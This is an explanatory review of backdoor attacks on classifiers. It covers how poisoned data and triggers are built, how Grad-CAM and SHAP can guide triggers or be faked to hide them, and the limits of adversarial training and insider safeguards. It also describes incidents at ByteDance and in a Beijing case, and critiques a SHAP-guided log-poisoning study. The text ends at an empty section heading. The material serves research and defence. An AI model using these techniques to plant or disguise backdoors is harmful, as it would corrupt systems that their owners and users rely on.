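# Backdoors planted by insiders with the help of explanation tools, and adversarial training as a defence

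## Background: backdoors, explanation methods and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Nearly all are now neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled example images through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on those examples. Whoever supplies the examples therefore has considerable influence over what the trained network does.

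A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or written into such a network. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary images, but when a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in an image, it returns a label the attacker chose beforehand (the target class). Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes that fool a network nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to find an existing weakness instead of installing one.

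In an early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued that subverting one member of a company's data collection team would be enough to plant a backdoor in a face recognition system. An insider may also be able to reach the training code, the weights or the explanation tools, which score how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. These tools can help an attacker decide where to put a trigger, and can also help a defender find one. One candidate defence is adversarial training, a way of hardening networks against adversarial examples that some researchers hoped would also remove backdoors.

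### How poisoned data teaches a shortcut

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the basic recipe in *BadNets*. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label, and trains the network as usual. In one experiment the images were American traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target class was "speed limit". The resulting network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so it would have passed a routine accuracy check. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

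In a poisoned dataset, some stop signs carry a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The sign itself doesn't support that label, because all the unmarked stop signs have a different one, but the square does, because every image with the square has the same label. A rule that predicts "speed limit" from the square removes the error on all the poisoned images at once and adds almost none on the clean images, where the square never appears. Such a rule is usually called a shortcut, because it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as deliberately planted versions of the spurious correlations that datasets often contain by accident.

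Networks tend to learn a backdoor early in training. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that in most settings the error on poisoned images fell much faster than the error on clean ones, and faster still with more poison or a stronger trigger. The likely reason is that all the poisoned images push the weights towards one class, while clean images push them towards many. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes the early learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit the simplest predictive feature first. In some runs with BadNets patches, however, the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a working backdoor, so a defence that relies on early learning can miss some backdoors.

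The shortcut leaves traces in the network. In their simplest test, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded only to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a geometric account. A network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then classifies the features. Adding the trigger shifts the features into a region where the network assigns the target label whatever the image shows. Other patterns can produce much the same shift, so a defence that neutralises the original trigger may leave the region in place.

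In the digit experiment, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough. Chen and colleagues needed far less, achieving a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000. That is below 0.01% of the dataset, but a much larger share of the images labelled as an average target. The dataset covered 1,283 people, so the average person had fewer than 500 images, and 50 extra ones would make up roughly a tenth of the images labelled as that person.

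The theoretical paper *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, September 2026) helps to explain why a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. It exactly solves a deliberately tiny model, in which a single artificial neuron has to separate two clouds of data points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud by a trigger and flips the labels of those points. If the neuron can only use fixed features, the trigger strength the attacker needs scales as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poison to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt its feature to the data, as real networks do, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases the change in clean accuracy is of order π², which is negligible for small π.

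The theorem somewhat favours the attacker, because it assumes the neuron has the feature direction best suited to detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let ordinary training find the direction, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum overlap. Their experiments with neural networks on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) were consistent with the theory. Feature-learning networks needed a weaker trigger at every level of poisoning they tried.

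### Kinds of trigger

For a patch trigger, the poisoned image x' is

x' = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and m is a mask, a grid the size of the image with 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the trigger replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a 3 × 3 checkerboard on CIFAR-10 images, which replaces nine of an image's 1,024 pixels.

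Blending, which comes from Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole image instead:

x' = (1 − a)x + at

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the trigger is. With a = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) under a white trigger pixel of 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. The attacker can use one value of a in training and another in the attack itself. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the blend to a pair of sunglasses, mixed it faintly (a = 0.2) into 57 training images of faces, and then tested with the glasses at full strength. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Someone checking the training images would therefore have to notice a much fainter pair of glasses than the one the attacker later wears.

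Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a warp as the trigger, shifting the image's existing pixels along a fixed, smooth field instead of adding a pattern. People who inspected the warped images mistook 38.6% of them for untouched ones, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. A network trained in the simplest way on such images learned incidental pixel artefacts, which made the backdoor easy to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained on randomly warped images with correct labels, until only the chosen warp activated the backdoor.

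Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. It appeals to an insider because dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels, leaves stop signs marked "speed limit" for any colleague to find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that mislabelled images can be found with little effort. They hid 100 of them among 50,000 images, trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and looked at the 300 images from the larger set that it fitted worst. About 20 of those were poisoned.

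However, adding only a patch to correctly labelled images mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got a success rate above 50% for only one class. This follows from the shortcut argument, because a model can already easily classify a bird labelled "bird", so the patch doesn't help it. They therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify without the trigger, for instance by adding small perturbations computed on a surrogate model (a stand-in that the attacker trains), so that the trigger became the easier cue again.

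Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat labelling and trigger type as separate axes because a patch trigger can be used with correct or false labels.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it labels correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that it assigns to the target class. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. If the classifier labels 9,400 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. To measure the ASR, an evaluator adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class. If the classifier assigns 8,550 of these to the target class, the ASR is 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%.

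Turner and colleagues exclude test images that belong to the target class, but the formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey averages over all test images. For a strong attack the difference is trivial. In the example, the success rate rises from 95% to 95.5% if all 1,000 target-class images keep their label. The difference is much larger when a defence succeeds. If only 90 of the other 9,000 images still flip, the narrower definition gives 1% and the wider one about 11%, which makes it look as if the backdoor partly survived.

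Clean accuracy is an average, so it can also hide a large drop in a single class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate.

### What Grad-CAM and SHAP put out

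Grad-CAM and SHAP both produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to a single prediction. They differ in the information they require about the network and in the form of their output.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that produces heatmaps for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where its pattern occurs. For a chosen class, say "speed limit", the method calculates how strongly the class score would respond to a change in each feature map of the last convolutional layer. It averages this response (the gradient) over each map to give the map a single weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class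 remains.

For the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the heatmap was a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches over the original picture. On a typical input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. So the heatmap can show that the lower part of a stop sign led the network to answer "speed limit", but it can't trace the outline of a trigger a few pixels wide. Computing the heatmap also requires access to the inside of the network.

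SHAP gives each input feature a signed number for its contribution to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Suppose the average probability of "speed limit" is 0.30 and the network gives 0.90 for a red octagon with a yellow square on it. Revealing the square first raises the expected output from 0.30 to 0.95, and revealing the shape then lowers it to 0.90. Revealing the shape first lowers it from 0.30 to 0.05, and revealing the square then raises it to 0.90. The square contributes 0.65 in one order and 0.85 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.75. The shape's value is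 −0.15, and the two values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.90 and 0.30.

The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Practitioners therefore use approximations. Kernel SHAP hides various subsets of the features, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear regression to them. It works on any model and needs only the outputs, so an insider would need less access to use it. Tree SHAP is a faster variant for models built from decision trees. For images, practitioners commonly score blocks of neighbouring pixels as single features. A drawback of these approximations is that practical versions often assume that features vary independently, which is not true of neighbouring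 parts of a photograph.

### Guide, inspection tool, target

Attributions can play three quite different parts in a backdoor attack, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

An attacker can use explanation methods to choose where to place a trigger. The regions of an image that a heatmap marks as carrying the most weight in a prediction are plausible places. *BadPatches* (2025), an attack on vision networks that divide an image into patches, has a variant that confines the trigger to the 10% of patches with the highest scores. An attacker who can't open the victim's network may compute the scores on a surrogate instead and hope that they also hold for the victim's network.

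A defender can use the same heatmap for inspection. If the evidence for "speed limit" sits on a small square in the corner of a stop sign, something is wrong. Nguyen and Tran describe two early defences of this sort. One compared Grad-CAM maps of a clean image with and without a suspected trigger. The other used the maps to find suspicious regions in incoming images, then pasted those regions onto clean images to see whether the label changed. Nguyen and Tran objected that such methods assume the trigger is a patch. A heatmap can't isolate a warp in the same way, because a warp has no single location.

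Attackers can also tamper with the explanation itself. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted the common attacks on explanations and related fairness measures into ten types. Some alter the input or the training data, and others alter the model. The most troubling type for backdoors is "full disguise", in which the trigger changes the prediction but the explanation stays close to the one a model without the backdoor would give for the clean image. A defender who relied on the heatmap would see nothing odd. In another type, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and replaces the explanation method with one that gives misleading output. This suits an insider who maintains the explanation tool but has no access to the weights.

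### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each example that an opponent could produce within set limits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

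θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. E is the average over the data. δ is a change to the image, and S is the perturbation set, the collection of all changes that the opponent may make. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging change in S, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

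The most common choice of S, called an L∞ ball, lets each pixel value rise or fall by at most ε, the budget. A typical budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale. An L2 ball instead limits the combined size of all the changes. Gao and colleagues also trained with spatial perturbations, which shift pixels around much as a warp does.

Finding the worst change exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves the pixel a small fixed step in that direction. The projection then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the edge of it. With a budget of eight and steps of two, a pixel whose original value is 100 might move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A further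 step to 110 would be brought back to 108. After several rounds, the training algorithm updates the weights using the altered image and its original label. Each round requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so the method needs a lot of computation.

If the loss is small for every change in S, then no change in S can fool the network on those examples. But projected gradient descent might miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and always ended at similar loss values, which is reassuring but not proof. A more important limitation for backdoors is that the guarantee covers only changes in S. A black-and-white checkerboard changes only nine pixels, but it can change them by 100 steps or more, far outside a budget of eight. A blend with a = 0.2 can move a pixel by up to 51. The formula also assumes that the labels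 are correct. A poisoned stop sign enters it with y = "speed limit", so training pushes the network to predict that false label robustly. Experiments on whether adversarial training weakens backdoors despite these limitations have had mixed results.

Even when used for its original purpose, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and gives only partial protection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard for a perturbation budget of 8/255. On average, they classified 87.5% of clean images correctly and 53.4% of images under a standard set of attacks. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.3%, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. Part of that gap in clean accuracy comes from the robust models' weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models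 lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy.

Some authors also use the name "adversarial training" for GAN augmentation, which is a different procedure. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that produces synthetic images and a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real ones. *GAN Augmentation* (2018) describes fitting a GAN to the training images, drawing new images from it, and adding them to the training set. The aim is usually to make up for scarce data. In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (2018), a classifier of liver lesions had only 182 real lesions to learn from, and adding synthetic ones raised its sensitivity from 78.6% to 85.7%.

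The adversary here is the discriminator, and its opponent is the generator. The classifier trains in the ordinary way on a larger set of images. Nothing searches for the change that would hurt the classifier most, so there is no inner maximisation, perturbation set or budget, and no guarantee of the kind Mądry and colleagues had in mind. The difference could be serious when the data is poisoned, because a generator that faithfully imitates a training set with yellow squares on some of its signs would probably produce more signs with yellow squares.

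## Case reports: what insiders can reach and what they are known to have done

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor first has to gain access to the training data, the code or the weights, while an insider already works with at least one of them. The insider's access determines what they can change and which records or colleagues might reveal the change.

The usual classification of attackers, from the US standards agency NIST, sorts them by what they control, regardless of whether they work for the victim (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The capabilities that matter most here are control of the training data, the labels, the source code and the model's weights. A backdoor also requires somebody to show the trigger to the finished model. For example, an insider who poisons a set of traffic sign images still needs a sticker on a real sign.

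### What each kind of insider can alter

A labeller can assign false labels, and a data contributor can submit images that already carry a trigger. Neither usually sees the rest of the project, but Chen and colleagues' attack with about 50 images suggests they don't need to. The safeguard that applies most directly to them is a provenance record, a log of who supplied or changed each item. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends an append-only ledger, in which nobody can overwrite an earlier entry and each person signs their changes with a cryptographic key.

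A signature identifies who made a change, but doesn't show that the change was harmless. If a labeller signs 50 false labels, the labels can be traced to that person, but nobody has a reason to check them. Having a second person relabel a random 1% of the dataset might provide a reason, but the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 is only about 40%, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. Relabelling also doesn't detect clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled.

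Data engineers handle images that have already passed that review. They routinely resize, crop and flip them, so an alteration at this stage resembles normal work. The NSA and its partners recommend storing every permanently altered image as a new entry with a note of the change. They also recommend hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does. Before each training run, the team should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. These measures assume that the engineer doesn't also control the keys and the ledger. It would also help to have a second reviewer compare images before and after processing, and to search routinely for near-duplicates, which the agencies suggest for reasons of accuracy. The basic BadNets recipe adds relabelled copies of training images, and two almost identical pictures with different labels ought to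 attract attention.

Someone who writes the training code can tamper with training without changing the stored data. The code determines what the network receives, so it can change images or labels in memory after the stored files have passed every hash check. It can also interfere with training in less obvious places, and Vassilev and colleagues give the random number generator and third-party libraries as examples. They cite one attack that manipulates the randomness in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to make a model worse at chosen classes.

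The natural safeguard is reproducible training, in which a second person runs the approved code on the approved data and checks that the same weights come out. But two untampered runs often end with different weights, because training involves random choices and some hardware doesn't perform its arithmetic in a fixed order. Vassilev and colleagues note that this makes verification harder, and they call robustness to supply-chain poisoning of models "a critical open problem". A team can fix the random choices in advance and pay for the second run. However, if the approved code contains the backdoor, the second run will reproduce it, so somebody still has to read the code.

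Someone who holds the weights may not need the original training data. In one early attack, the attackers worked out a suitable trigger from a finished network, then retrained the network on outside data to respond to it. Someone with the weights can also edit them directly. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration from November 2026 in which Microsoft researchers gave a language model a backdoor by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, warns about poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as well as poisoned datasets. Both concern language models, but an image classifier's weights are just as editable. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own machines, so each has a weaker form of this access.

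Signing the weights as soon as training ends lets whoever deploys them detect later edits, but not edits made before signing or by someone who has the signing key.

The maintainer of the explanation tool doesn't appear in NIST's list of capabilities. This person can't install a backdoor with the tool alone, but could falsify the heatmaps that might reveal one. To detect this, someone outside the team can keep the test images and run an independent copy of the explanation method on them. If the maintainer has falsified the heatmaps, they will differ from the independent ones. The heatmaps won't necessarily differ in a "full disguise" attack, which alters the model instead of the tool. Keeping the test images outside the team also prevents an insider from hiding a drop in accuracy on one class. It can't reveal the attack success rate, since the person keeping the images doesn't know the trigger.

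### Recorded incidents

The best-known case of an insider tampering with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. On 19 October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with its training tasks (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Fortune). It had dismissed the intern in August. According to the translation of the company's statement in Futurism, the interference affected a research project but no commercial projects, and did not involve ByteDance's large models. The intern belonged to an advertising technology team, according to Chen's South China Morning Post article *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

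Much of the rest is disputed. The headline on Rogelberg's article put the damage at $10 million, and people online claimed that the incident had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance called the online claims exaggerated. In November the company sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024) described the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement. A November report by TechNode (2024) adds that ByteDance dated the tampering to June and July and attributed it to the intern's dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. These are one party's allegations in a lawsuit. ByteDance's admission that an insider interfered with its training is better evidence, since the company had little to gain by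 making it up. None of these reports mentions a trigger or a target class.

A second case went through the courts, so its facts are better established. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026), a *Legal Daily* report, describes in detail what prosecutors called Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. In the summer of 2024, a technology company told an engineer's department three times to move its files to a new computing cluster, and said the department would lose access to the old one. The engineer acknowledged the notices. On 3 September the old login still worked, and the engineer used it to open another department's folder, ran a command that deleted everything in it without a confirmation prompt, and went home.

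The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, including several of the company's own models and their training data. The other department stopped all development work and spent almost 20 days recovering most of the data. The engineer claimed to have deleted the files by mistake. Prosecutors found chat messages about using the company's machines to train models for an outsider, and concluded that the engineer had deleted the files to free up space for this private work. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months, and an appeal failed on 26 June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

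The engineer destroyed data, and nobody suggested that the aim was to change how a model behaved. But the same access would probably have been enough to do that, since a login that can delete another department's training data can usually modify it too. Altering a few dozen images would not have stopped anyone's work or led operations staff to the engineer's computer. A very basic safeguard failed, because the company had announced the end of the department's access without disabling the login.

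Other recent insider cases at AI companies involve spying or theft. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case as a reason to tighten controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). In September 2026 a US judge sentenced a former Google engineer to a year less a day in prison for stealing trade secrets about AI supercomputing (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Neither case involved tampering with a model. They are relevant to backdoors only because access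 to sensitive information can make later tampering more effective. For example, an attacker who has copied the training data and the network's design can build a much better surrogate model.

### No public case of a backdoored image classifier

There appears to be no public case of an insider planting a backdoor in an image classifier. None of the incidents above involved an explanation tool, whereas the assumed insider in the CERT study uses SHAP scores to guide how they poison activity logs.

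Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning attacks, on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three, outsiders exploited a system that kept learning from whatever the public sent it, and none of the systems was an image classifier. Vassilev and colleagues say the list is short because it is hard to gain control over a training process. That explanation is reasonable for outsiders but doesn't apply to people whose job is to run the training.

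A better reason to think such backdoors are rare is that attackers often have easier methods, and so have little reason to recruit an insider. The attacks on deployed image systems that Vassilev and colleagues describe are mostly crude. One man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which relied on tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

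However, the public record would look much the same if a fair number of insiders had planted backdoors. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes attacks on availability, which stop a system from working properly, from attacks on integrity, which make it give the answers an attacker wants. The ByteDance and Beijing cases both look like attacks on availability, which people tend to notice because training fails or files disappear. A backdoor is an attack on integrity that leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so it may go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger, and perhaps even after that.

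Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they do find. ByteDance did not comment publicly until about two months after the dismissal, once an account had circulated on WeChat. Prosecutors publicised the Beijing case almost two years after the deletion.

The lack of any publicly known case does little to rule out that insiders have planted backdoors in image classifiers. Suppose they had planted 30, and each had a 2% chance of being both discovered and made public. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The real numbers are unknown. The reported cases are good evidence that people with legitimate access, or access their employer forgot to remove, sometimes damage AI development. But they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there is no count of the companies where it didn't happen or of the incidents that nobody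 noticed.

### What the official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners address insiders directly. They write that an organisation must secure data "against insider threats and malicious network activity" from the moment it takes the data in. The signed ledger is meant to prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected, which is the right aim against an insider who already has permission to edit.

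Most of the guide's detailed examples, though, concern outsiders who poison public data. In one, an attacker buys expired web domains that a published image dataset still links to, and replaces the pictures. Buying enough domains to do this can cost as little as $60. In another, an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot. For image datasets, the agencies recommend publishing a hash with each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed since. This works well against an outsider who swaps a picture later, but it can't detect poisoning by an insider before the hash is computed.

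Two other recommendations suit backdoors poorly. The agencies suggest adding more harmless training data, including small variations on existing images, until it heavily outnumbers the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues needed so few poisoned examples that a team may have to add a very large amount of harmless data, and Seddik and Seddik's theorem supports the same conclusion. If the team doesn't know which images are poisoned and so generates variations of all of them, it multiplies the poisoned ones too.

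The agencies' rule of thumb for systems in use is that slow changes in performance probably mean real-world data has drifted away from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. A classifier that already had a backdoor when it entered service would show no abrupt change, and its owner would normally have no untampered version to compare it with.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend similar protections for data, namely access controls, provenance records and checks that nobody has altered the files. They are more cautious about filtering out poisoned examples, which works better against attacks that alter a large share of the data than against stealthy ones. They also describe poison forensics, which can start only after someone notices an attack in use, and which traces it back to the training examples that caused it. Combined with a signed ledger, this could help trace a misread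 stop sign to the account that added the images.

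## One combined study: SHAP-guided poisoning of insider-threat logs

Gayathri, Sajjanhar and Xiang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Mitigating Insider-Driven XAI-Based Backdoor Attacks*, combined an insider attack, a trigger chosen with SHAP, and a defence they call adversarial training. Their data are tables of employees' computer activity rather than images, and the classifier is meant to spot employees who steal data or sabotage their employer. The study therefore involves two kinds of insider: the attacker, who poisons the training data, and malicious users, whom the classifier is supposed to catch in the logs. The attacker wants the classifier to label malicious activity as normal, so "normal" is the target class.

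The paper concludes that adversarial training "considerably reduces backdoor attacks". Its experiments don't support this, mainly because it never compares the attack's success rate with and without the defence.

### Synthetic logs with very few malicious rows

The logs come from the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built with the company ExactData. Real records of insider attacks are hard to obtain, so *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) proposed that researchers use synthetic ones. The dataset simulates 500 days of logons, web visits, file transfers, device use and email at an imaginary organisation, and includes a few scripted crimes. In one scenario, a user logs in after hours, copies files to removable drives and uploads them to WikiLeaks before leaving the organisation. In another, a system administrator steals a supervisor's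 password with a keylogger and sends an alarming mass email.

Gayathri and colleagues used versions 4.2 and 5.2. Malicious rows make up 966 of the 330,452 rows in v4.2 (0.29%) and 906 of the 1,048,575 in v5.2 (0.09%). But the paper's text gives the malicious share of v4.2 as about 1.278%. It also describes v5.2 as having 30 insiders in five scenarios, while the paper's table lists 99 in four. The v5.2 row count is exactly the number of records that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so a spreadsheet program may have truncated the data.

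Version 4.2 is a fairly easy test. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT data and found that nearly half relied on v4.2, which has 70 malicious users among 1,000. The more realistic v6.2 has five among 4,000. They argue that scores on v4.2 overstate how well a detector would work in practice, and that studies split their training and test data in too many different ways to be comparable. Gayathri and colleagues' scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing the models within their paper.

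### From SHAP values to a trigger

The attacker in the study can read and change training data but can't see the victim model's structure or weights. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on part of the data using XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Tree SHAP then gives every feature in every row a score, which is positive if the feature moves the surrogate's prediction towards "malicious" and negative if it moves it towards "normal".

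To rank the features, the attacker averages the size of these scores over all M rows, ignoring their signs:

I_j = (1/M) × Σ_i |φ_ij|

φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j in row i, and I_j is the importance of feature j. A feature with SHAP values of +0.4, −0.2, 0 and −0.2 in four rows has an importance of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The attacker selects influential features that help the surrogate recognise normal activity, and the values chosen for these features form the trigger. The attacker writes those values into selected training rows, leaves the other features unchanged, and gives the altered rows the target label, which makes this dirty-label poisoning. Finally, the attacker tries the poisoned rows on the surrogate to check that the attack works.

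Gayathri and colleagues say that the attack is most efficient with few features, but they keep any feature with an importance above zero, which excludes little except the features that the surrogate never uses. According to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), Severi and colleagues had used SHAP values before this study to choose trigger features in an attack on malware classifiers, and had left the labels correct.

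It is less clear how the attacker would use the trigger in a real company. Gayathri and colleagues assume that the attacker can tamper with data during testing as well as training. An attacker who can alter live logs could perhaps delete the incriminating entries instead. Without that access, malicious users would have to make their logs show the trigger values through their own behaviour while stealing the data, which would rule out many combinations of features.

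### Six classifiers and three GANs

The attack targeted six classifiers. Three were ensembles of decision trees (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). The other three were neural networks: SNN-MLP, which has only fully connected layers; SNN-1DCNN, which adds one-dimensional convolutions; and TabNet, which is designed for tabular data and selects features in several steps. Each classifier had to separate normal activity from the different malicious scenarios.

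Gayathri and colleagues' defence adds synthetic malicious rows from three GANs to the training data. All three can generate rows for a requested scenario. The CGAN is the basic version, the ACGAN has a discriminator that also predicts the class, and the CWGAN-GP has a different training objective and a penalty that make training more stable. This defence is GAN augmentation, although they call it adversarial training. In a side experiment, they generated training samples with standard attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which changes an input in the direction that raises the loss. That is closer to adversarial training in the usual sense, but they compared only the classifiers' general performance and did not test this training against the backdoor.

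They measured general performance with precision, recall and the F-score. For a given class, precision (P) is the share of rows the model assigns to that class that actually belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of that class's rows that the model finds. The F-score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

On unpoisoned data, augmentation with the CWGAN-GP raised the six classifiers' mean F-score from 0.45 to 0.77 on v4.2 and from 0.26 to 0.80 on v5.2. Malicious rows are rare in the original data, so most of the classifiers had struggled to learn from them. The synthetic rows provided many more malicious examples.

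### An attack success rate without a control

The reported ASR ranged from 82% to 100%. XGBoost had 100% on both versions of the data, as one might expect since the surrogate was also XGBoost. SNN-MLP was the most resistant, at 82% on v4.2 and 86% on v5.2.

These figures are hard to interpret because Gayathri and colleagues define the ASR as successful attacks divided by attempts, but don't say which rows count as attempts. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the usual definition, which counts only malicious rows with the trigger added. More than 99% of the CERT rows are normal, so if the attempts included normal rows with the trigger added, a classifier without a backdoor could score close to 100% just by labelling the normal rows correctly.

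Even under the stricter definition, a high ASR might not be due to the poisoning. The trigger replaces influential features with values that suggest normal activity, which could fool even an unpoisoned classifier. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem on a physics dataset, where one trigger made even the clean model predict the target class in most cases.

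A weak detector could also miss malicious rows with or without a trigger. TabNet's average recall on the original v5.2 data was 0.204. If that average gives equal weight to five classes (normal and four scenarios), as the numbers suggest, a classifier that labelled every row as normal would score 0.20. An ASR of 95% for such a model would not be evidence of a backdoor. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to test an unpoisoned model on the triggered rows.

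### Poisoning rate and the value of SHAP

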